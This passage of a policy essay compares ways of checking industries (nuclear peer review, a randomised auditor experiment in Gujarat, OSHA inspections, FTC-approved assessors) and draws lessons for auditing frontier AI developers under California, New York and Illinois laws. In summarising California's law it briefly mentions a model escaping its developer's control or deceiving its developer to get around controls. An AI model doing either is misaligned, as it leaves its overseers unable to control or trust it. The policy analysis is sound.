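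But GAO also found that the institute's secrecy had led the public regulator to disclose less. The commission normally sent the industry a public notice when it learned of a problem that might affect several plants. On about 12 occasions in two years, it sent none because the institute had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned faulty settings on pressure-relief valves, which could have made it harder to shut a plant down safely. GAO recommended that the commission publish its notices even when the institute had covered the same problem.

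The commission had also cut back one of its own inspection programmes in 1982, partly because the institute was doing similar work, but it continued to inspect plants independently. From August 1990 it required its inspectors at each plant to read the institute's reports and make sure that the utility had told the commission about any significant safety problem. Confidential peer review is much less risky when a public inspector on the same site can read the results.

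### Why the two schemes differed

Both industries started with a disaster and a shared reputation to protect. They differed mainly in their checks and in what happened after a bad result.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to about 180 companies | 26 utilities around 2010 |
| Who checked | The company itself | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities |
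| Consequence within the industry | Mild pressure at meetings | Grades shown to all chief executives, and higher premiums |
| Public regulator | No outside enforcement of the codes | A federal agency that could close a plant |
| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Reduced by government regulation |

King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions, administered by outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance. According to the Tuck School of Business, King later argued that effective schemes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, together with clear and impartial checks.

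Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in the number of companies, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that one developer's failure can bring scrutiny to all of them. Its competition is more like the chemical industry's. A utility lost little by letting another utility's engineers walk around its plant, but an AI developer that let a rival's engineers study an unreleased model could give away its main commercial advantage. US antitrust law also often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. An AI industry body would therefore need neutral inspectors and someone else to impose serious sanctions.

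### The hired auditor's conflict of interest

A company that wants an outside check without letting its rivals in can hire an auditor, as the signatories of the White House Accord promised to do. The company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain how this arrangement can make the findings unreliable even if nobody offers a bribe.

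Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brings in business. If both sides more or less know what the report will conclude, neither has a financial reason to measure anything. The price of an audit can then fall below the cost of doing one properly, and honest auditors lose work. Some psychologists also argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial however hard they try.

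Auditors also have reason to report truthfully, because one whose false report is discovered can lose its licence or reputation. Large firms in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration helps, but they note that even in very concentrated US audit markets, reporting has not stayed reliable without public oversight.

### The Gujarat experiment

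Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant hires the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already required auditors to hold a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate.

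These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the audit in four ways:

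- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
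- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also arranged back-checks at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance, so they could compare the two systems.

The hired auditors had been inventing results. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% of the same plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the hired auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

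Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants assigned by the researchers than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but where a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. Accurate audits gave plants a reason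 to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, since reported pollution jumped just as those payments began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fees without reporting more accurately, and without assignment, they would still have competed to seem lenient. A government or company that adopted only the cheapest part could not expect the same result.

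The reform had other limits. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, so better auditing did not raise participation. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might have started to collude with auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of about $7,300.

AI audits would also be harder to repeat than water tests. Two teams can sample water from the same pipe a week apart and expect similar readings. A second team auditing an AI model would need the same version of the model, the same access and a comparable amount of computing power. Otherwise, the company could blame any difference in results on different test conditions.

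### Factories that passed before they failed

An independent auditor can still miss a hazard. Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, in August 2012. In September a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. RINA, an Italian company, had issued the certificate, relying on a local firm to inspect the factory. SA8000 covers health and safety, including fire precautions, so the auditors missed hazards they were supposed to check for.

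The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the clothing factories inside it under a European retailers' programme for checking working conditions. The programme did not include an engineering assessment of the building, so a careful, honest auditor could still have approved a factory in a building that was about to collapse. The Bangladesh Accord, which brands and unions signed afterwards, included structural inspections.

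Assigning and paying auditors differently might have helped at Ali Enterprises, where the inspection was poor. It would not have helped at Rana Plaza unless the inspection's scope had also been wider. The "as intended" test in the White House Accord leaves a similar gap in scope.

In the summer of 1984, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a special team to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to examine how managers controlled its operations. The plant later lost its feedwater system through a series of equipment failures and operator errors. GAO reports that the commission replaced this type of inspection with one that examined a particular safety system in depth, including the hardware, and traced any fault back to its management cause. An AI auditor who only reads the company's procedures and interviews its managers could miss a fault in the same way, and would need to test the monitoring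 system directly.

### Assessors whom the regulator approves

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used an arrangement halfway between a hired auditor and a public inspector. When it settled privacy cases with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012, it ordered each company to have its privacy programme assessed every two years for twenty years. Each company chose and paid its assessor, but a commission official had to approve the choice.

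Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. In that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users through an app. The regulator had approved PwC as a qualified assessor, but this approval did not change who paid PwC or what it had to test.

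In 2018, the lawyer Megan Gray made the broader criticism that people wrongly called these reports audits. In an audit, an outsider tests a company against an independent standard, whereas these assessors could rely heavily on management's statements about its controls. The public versions also left out so much that outsiders could not judge the work.

The commission accepted part of this criticism when it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Its new order required the assessor to gather facts and run tests independently rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. It also banned the company from misleading the assessor and let the commission remove an assessor it had approved. An AI regulator could copy these sensible changes, although under the order the company still selects and pays the assessor.

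### Rules for appointing auditors

This evidence supports several rules for appointing an AI auditor:

- Someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor.
- A common fund pays a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work.
- A second team repeats part of the work without notice, and the auditor's future pay or appointments depend on how well the results agree.
- The report goes to a body that can act on it, at the same time as it goes to the company.
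- An outsider helps to set the scope, which includes tests of the systems themselves as well as the company's procedures.

The rules on assignment, payment and repeated tests have the best support, since the Gujarat experiment tested them together. The experiment also gives some support to sending reports to a body with real powers, because the plants that cut their pollution were those most exposed to penalties from the regulator. The evidence for the rule on scope comes from individual disasters, which show that a narrow audit can miss a fatal hazard but not how often this happens. Yearly rotation may not suit AI, because an auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

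The White House Accord contains none of these rules, but its signatories could adopt most of them without a new law. For example, they could pay into a shared fund and let an independent body choose each company's auditor.

Applying the Gujarat measures to frontier AI would run into a shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of the people with the right skills work for the developers or used to. Random assignment makes little difference if there are only two or three auditors to choose from. A threat to drop a bad auditor isn't credible when there is no replacement, and a back-check needs a second team as capable as the first.

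The nuclear institute dealt with a similar shortage by matching industry salaries and borrowing staff from its members. By 2010 it had about 400 employees and a yearly budget of $99 million. AI companies could afford similar spending, but rivalry between them would make it much harder to use borrowed staff. Training new assessors would also take longer than the three months the signatories of the White House Accord gave themselves to hire their auditors.

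## Statutory inspection in labour law

A labour inspector is a public official, so an employer cannot choose, pay or dismiss one, as a company can with a hired auditor.

The main international standard is the *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 1947. States that ratify it must employ inspectors as public officials with secure jobs and bar them from any financial interest in the businesses they supervise. The United States has not ratified it, but its federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has broadly similar powers. OSHA covers private employers in 29 states, and the others run their own programmes.

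### An inspection from start to finish

No agency can inspect every workplace, so it has to set priorities. OSHA puts imminent danger first, followed by severe injuries, complaints, referrals from other agencies, and planned inspections in dangerous industries. In the 2024 fiscal year it made 17,170 planned inspections, about as many as it made in response to complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025).

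Planned visits depend partly on injury figures that employers report themselves. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing sites by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, and misses firms that under-report or whose hazards haven't seriously hurt anyone yet. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that between 2016 and 2020 an average of 59% of establishments failed to file their required yearly injury reports, and that OSHA could not tell whether a particular establishment had to file one.

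Convention 81 lets inspectors enter a workplace without notice at any hour of the day or night ("The World and Japan" Database, 1947). In the United States, giving an employer unauthorised warning of an OSHA inspection is a crime, but the employer can refuse entry until the inspector has a warrant.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that OSHA could not search business premises without a warrant unless the owner consented. The case began on 11 September 1975, when an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a search warrant, but the inspector didn't have one.

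The ruling lets OSHA get a warrant without showing that the firm has probably broken the law. According to the Supreme Court, the agency need only satisfy a judge that it chose the site under reasonable standards, such as a neutral plan for inspecting high-risk industries. A judge can also issue the warrant without first hearing from the employer. Still, an employer who turns an inspector away gains some time, which can be enough to fix a violation such as a locked fire exit before the inspector returns.

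Three years later the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to enter mines without a warrant. The mine-safety statute fixed how often they had to visit, which left them little room to single out a particular owner. Legislators who wanted unannounced inspections of AI developers could set a similar schedule.

Once inside, the inspector shows credentials and explains why OSHA chose the workplace and what the inspection will cover. Representatives of the employer and the employees can join the tour. The inspector also examines the injury records and interviews employees in private. Under Convention 81, inspectors can also copy documents and take samples. They must keep trade secrets, even after leaving the service, and must not reveal who complained or even that a complaint prompted the visit. These duties are a reasonable starting point for addressing AI developers' worries about outsiders learning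 their secrets.

If the inspector finds violations, OSHA issues a citation with a proposed penalty and a date for correcting each fault. The Department of Labor (2026) described one such case in July. On 7 January, a worker using a mini-excavator to clear dirt from under a school in Converse, Texas, died after becoming trapped between the machine and a concrete beam. The building contractor had removed the rollover protection from its excavators so that they would fit. OSHA cited the contractor for one wilful violation and 15 serious ones, including failures to test the air and train employees, and proposed penalties of $276,399. It also cited the staffing company that had supplied other workers. The announcement came six months after the death, which is also the legal time limit for issuing a citation.

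The employer then has 15 working days to contest the citation, the penalty or the correction date, according to OSHA. It can ask for an informal meeting with the agency's area director or take the case to an independent review commission. In fiscal year 2015, 65% of inspections with a citation ended in an informal or expedited settlement, and informal settlements cut the penalty by about 41% on average, according to ISHN, a trade magazine.

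OSHA has a good reason to settle, even at these discounts. An employer that contests a citation in good faith doesn't have to correct the fault until the commission issues its final order, so it can keep using a machine that the inspector considers dangerous. Even when the danger is imminent, OSHA has to ask a federal court to stop the work. Convention 81, by contrast, provides for orders that take effect immediately. An AI inspectorate would need that power, since a developer could release a model, profit from it and replace it before an ordinary appeal was over.

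Finally, the employer has to prove that it has corrected the fault. It must certify the correction within ten days of the due date and, for the worst violations, send evidence such as photographs or receipts. It must also tell the affected employees, which is an easy and useful check because they know whether, for example, a missing guard is back on the machine. OSHA can return to verify the work and can fine the employer for each day that the fault remains.

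### The effect on injuries

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected firms tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also usually fall after a bad year, even without an inspection.

This problem can be avoided in California, where the state agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones between 1996 and 2006, all with a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size where they could.

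The study counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. Employers' safety logs would have been misleading, because inspectors often make firms keep better records. Injuries can then appear to rise just because the firm has started writing them down.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, added that the decline seemed to last at least five years.

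The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Estimates of the effect on employment ranged from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was wider, from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a real loss in sales.

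Levine slightly overstated the study's design in calling it a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard". The researchers did not know which firms were in the pool from which California drew its sample, so they had to build their own comparison group. For that reason, the Department of Labor's review classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate", though the department accepted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

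The same team later studied a real lottery, in which OSHA randomly selected some of the country's most hazardous workplaces for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Among the 13,251 establishments analysed, those selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the research. Because OSHA inspected only about 80% of those selected, the estimated effect of an actual inspection was 4%. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study again found no significant effect on the businesses.

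The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period probably explains some of the difference. The team had also worked on adjusting for the many control-group establishments that OSHA later inspected anyway, which make inspections look less effective than they are. Together, the two studies suggest that an inspection prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of injuries. The 2023 paper also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the sites where inspections would help most.

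Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect an effect of this size. Nobody could run a comparable study of AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and accidents are rare, though potentially enormous.

### Publicity and nearby workplaces

An inspection can also change conditions at workplaces that the inspector never visits. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent them to local newspapers and trade publications.

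In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger penalty. The agency had told only its own staff about the rule, so employers had no obvious way to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff. Johnson could therefore compare OSHA's later findings at other workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with its findings at those near employers just below it.

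After a press release, OSHA found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The effect was weaker further away but still visible up to 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and injuries fell too. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His earlier draft, Johnson (2017), conservatively put the figure at 40 or more. The figure therefore depends on the method, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

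Workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Employers' fear of embarrassment doesn't explain this difference. Johnson argues that bad publicity gives workers a reason to demand safer conditions, while a union gives them the power to insist. Customers can sometimes exert similar pressure. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavourings supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations.

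An AI regulator could publish its findings just as cheaply, but they would have the same effect only if they reached people who could put pressure on the developers, such as large customers, insurers or the developers' own researchers.

### The shortage of inspectors

OSHA and its state counterparts have 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or one for roughly every 7,300. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises these and other recent figures from the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, which is campaigning for more inspectors. The 618 federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace they cover once. That figure exaggerates the gap a little, because OSHA visits a steelworks far more often than an accountant's office, but it has more than doubled since 1991, when it was 84 years.

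Low penalties make the shortage worse. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in the 2025 fiscal year, and the median penalty when a worker died was $16,550. An employer that weighed the chance of an inspection and the likely fine against the cost of complying would often find it cheaper to ignore the law.

A legislature can also limit an inspectorate through its budget. Every year Congress attaches a condition to OSHA's funding that restricts inspections of small employers in low-risk industries. In September 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that OSHA might have broken this rule nearly 500 times in 14 months, as Occupational Health & Safety reported. OSHA checked 27 of the cases, found that four met none of the permitted exceptions, and blamed coding errors for the rest.

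In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (2010), David Weil, an economist who later ran the Labor Department's wage enforcement division, proposed a way for a small inspectorate to achieve more. In many industries, large companies contract out work but still control the conditions under which it is done. A clothing brand, for example, can set prices so low and deadlines so tight that a sewing contractor can hardly make money without underpaying its staff. If inspectors fine that contractor, the next one faces the same pressure. Weil therefore wanted inspectors to identify the firms at the top of an industry that set the terms and concentrate on them.

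US federal law prohibits firms from shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them were paid less than the legal wage. In the 1990s the Labor Department began using this rule to hold up deliveries in the garment industry. Retailers wanted fresh stock quickly, so a delay could cost a clothing manufacturer far more than a fine. Many manufacturers agreed to monitor their contractors, sometimes with unannounced payroll checks, and Weil's research linked the stricter forms of monitoring to large falls in minimum-wage violations.

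The strategy needs some legal power over the firm at the top, which often isn't the workers' employer. That is easier in AI, where a few developers supply models to thousands of other businesses. An inspectorate for those developers would already cover the top of the industry, and it could visit each of them many times a year if it found enough qualified testers.

### Workers who don't complain

Employees know far more about their workplace than an outsider does, so using their complaints to decide where to send scarce inspectors seems sensible. This works only if the employees in the most danger are willing to complain.

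In *Why Complain?* (2005), David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared the rate of complaints in different US industries with estimates of how often employers there broke wage and safety laws. The two matched poorly. Some industries with bad conditions produced few complaints, so an agency that mostly followed complaints would neglect those industries.

Weil and Pyles explained workers' decisions about whether to complain by what they gain and risk. A worker who reports a dangerous machine may lose their job, while everyone who uses the machine benefits from the repair. The worker also has to know the law and believe that the agency will act. People with insecure jobs, poor English or no legal right to work in the country are often exposed to the worst conditions and have the most to lose. Unions help because they can explain the law and share the risk.

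Employees of AI developers are much better paid and can find other work more easily, but they still face a version of the same problem. An employee who complains risks their career and perhaps valuable shares, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces that risk. But the wider public, which could suffer most from a dangerous model, can't see inside the company, so it has nothing specific to complain about. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to make planned visits even if it received no complaints.

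Planned visits won't get frightened workers to talk, however. As a remedy, Janice Fine and Jennifer Gordon's *Strengthening Labor Standards Enforcement through Partnerships with Workers' Organizations* (2010) proposed that inspectorates work formally with unions and community groups that workers already trusted, an arrangement now called co-enforcement. The organisations find witnesses, collect evidence and watch for retaliation, while the state keeps the power to investigate and punish.

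One example comes from California's cleaning industry, where many employees work at night in other companies' buildings. A government inspector who visited during office hours would have met almost no cleaners. The janitors' union and unionised cleaning firms jointly set up a watchdog, which sent investigators, some of them former janitors, to talk to cleaners during their shifts. When payroll records were false, the investigators could work out the hours people had actually worked and take the evidence to the state's labour agency.

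Employers may reasonably object that such a partner has interests of its own. A union can use an investigation to put pressure on non-union firms, and the unionised contractors who paid for the California watchdog stood to gain if cheaper rivals got into trouble. Fine and Gordon's division of labour partly addresses this objection, because public officials must still verify the evidence and decide the case. They also thought these partnerships needed steady funding and clear roles, since an agency that consults its partners only occasionally won't learn much from them.

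Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the janitors' union. Professional associations or independent researchers could pass on evidence from worried staff, but they would first have to earn the same kind of trust.

### Self-regulation under independent monitoring

If inspectors are scarce and companies already run their own compliance systems, the state could try to make those systems more reliable. Cynthia Estlund, a labour law scholar, argued for this in *Rebuilding the Law of the Workplace in an Era of Self-Regulation* (2005). Union membership in US private companies had collapsed, and courts and regulators increasingly gave employers credit for having internal procedures. For example, an employer with a proper complaints process could sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment. Estlund worried that companies would set up procedures that looked good in court but did little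 for their workers.

She thought self-regulation was unavoidable, and she saw advantages in it, since managers can fix problems that no inspector will ever see. But she argued that the state should treat companies more lightly only if independent monitors checked their self-regulation and employees had a protected voice in it. Employees had to be able to report problems and challenge management's account without losing their jobs.

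A monitor who visits occasionally depends on employees to point out what management has hidden, and employees are more likely to talk if someone outside the company will listen. The monitor also has to be independent in practice, unlike the hired auditors in Gujarat.

Some critics find Estlund's proposal too optimistic. Without a union, employees may have little say in who the monitor is or what happens to the monitor's report. A state too weak to inspect workplaces may also be too weak to supervise the monitors. The proposal still relies on public enforcement, because employers have little reason to accept a demanding monitor unless the alternative is worse.

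OSHA has tried a version of this exchange since 1982. Under its Voluntary Protection Programs, an employer with a strong safety system can apply for recognition, and OSHA sends a team to examine the site before admitting it. OSHA then takes the site off its list for planned inspections but still responds to complaints and serious accidents. Members review their own systems every year, and OSHA re-examines those at the top level every three to five years. Employees must be involved in the safety system, but no independent monitor has to watch the site between OSHA's visits.

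OSHA has reported that the programme's members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. Levine told Congress that this proves very little, because a site needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. He asked his audience to imagine 100 firms with average injury rates that all adopt the programme's methods, and to suppose that the methods do nothing. After two years some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then look safer than other firms and safer than they used to be.

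In a 2009 review, GAO also found that OSHA's checks were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part, and that the agency had not properly measured whether the programme worked. OSHA was giving up planned visits without good evidence that members would stay safe without them. These findings don't prove that the programme is harmful, since a site with a good safety system may well need fewer inspections, and exempting it frees inspectors to go elsewhere.

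A similar programme for AI developers would be riskier. If a regulator offered fewer inspections to developers that reported few incidents, it would reward those that had been lucky or had not looked hard. Levine mentions a better precedent, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which encourages companies to find and report their own violations. Studies found it improved compliance on average, though not in all circumstances. Companies that take part can get lower penalties, but the agency doesn't promise to inspect them less.

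## Laws that make AI developers' promises enforceable

California, New York and Illinois have each made some of developers' promises legally binding, though none sends inspectors into developers' offices as OSHA sends them into factories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models nationwide. A state can also enforce a promise without a new law by suing a company that misled the public about its safety practices. The European Union has gone further and given its regulator the power to test the models itself.

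### A duty to follow the framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

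The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards required at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

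The law lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. A developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, for example, but could probably comply by saying that it hardly uses them. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason. The law would therefore still have allowed Anthropic to change its AI research threshold three times in under five months.

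However, a developer must follow its framework until it rewrites it. If it released a model that its framework required it to hold back, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general, who alone can sue for these penalties, could also sue over a materially false or misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

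The attorney general first has to find out about the breach, and SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a developer's premises or test a model. The state relies mainly on companies' own reports. Developers publish a report with each new model. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too.

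The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in would count only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators amended the bill during its passage to limit some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and remove contractors from the whistleblower protection.

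New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it requires developers to follow a published framework and uses the same size thresholds, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

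New York has also set up something closer to a regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an office in the Department of Financial Services carries out the law and can write rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more. The large developers share the office's costs, which should protect it from some of the budget pressure that has shrunk OSHA's coverage, although the legislature could still change the law.

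No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying its share. After a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement is much more like a business registration than a safety licence, because the office doesn't have to find a model safe before the company can use it.

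### Protection for staff who report

Without inspectors, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal what a company left out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

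If the company punishes such an employee, the law makes it easier for the employee to win in court. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary protection during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

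Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally.

These protections are strong for the people they cover, but they leave out many who could notice a problem. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and would be less protected when reporting something dangerous but legal. SB 53's own protection doesn't extend to contractors or to employees who go to a journalist.

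Although the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The portal may encourage people to come forward, but it doesn't give them the rights that SB 53 does if their employer finds out.

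Illinois protects covered employees and requires an anonymous reporting channel much like California's, but lawyers disagree about when the rules start. Davis Wright Tremaine gives 1 January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028. An employee considering a report during 2027 would first need legal advice on whether the protections apply, which undermines the rule's aim of making reporting feel safe.

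### Audits required by law

Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028 large developers must publish a framework and give it to an independent auditor, who checks every year whether they have followed it. Some duties begin a year earlier, including annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

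*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law requires developers to "retain" an independent third party as auditor. Because the developer appoints the auditor, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as the hired auditors in Gujarat.

Under the Illinois law, the full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to the National Law Review. This improves on the White House Accord, under which only the board receives the findings, because officials who can seek penalties learn what the auditor found. A company that skips the Illinois audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

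Like the White House Accord's audit, this one measures a company against rules it wrote itself. While the bill was in committee, the industry group TechNet also objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

An auditor can check many things without national standards, including whether the company ran every test its framework lists, whether it ran them before the release, and who approved the results. TechNet's objection is reasonable where a framework uses words like "significantly", but if a framework is too vague for an auditor to judge, the auditor can report that.

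The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. He is probably right about checking records and procedures, though auditors who can test a frontier model are still scarce. Legislators clarified what qualifications auditors need and moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives the market some time to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

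In 2025, California legislators proposed two ways of controlling AI auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use it as a defence if sued over harm the model caused.

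AB 1405 would make it easier to identify bad auditors, but the audited company could still choose and pay its own. SB 813 offers a stronger incentive but is riskier. If the state approved several certifying bodies, developers could go to the most lenient one, and its certificate would make it harder for injured people to win compensation. That legal protection would be justified only if the attorney general checked the certifiers' work, perhaps with repeat tests like the back-checks in Gujarat.

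The three enacted laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
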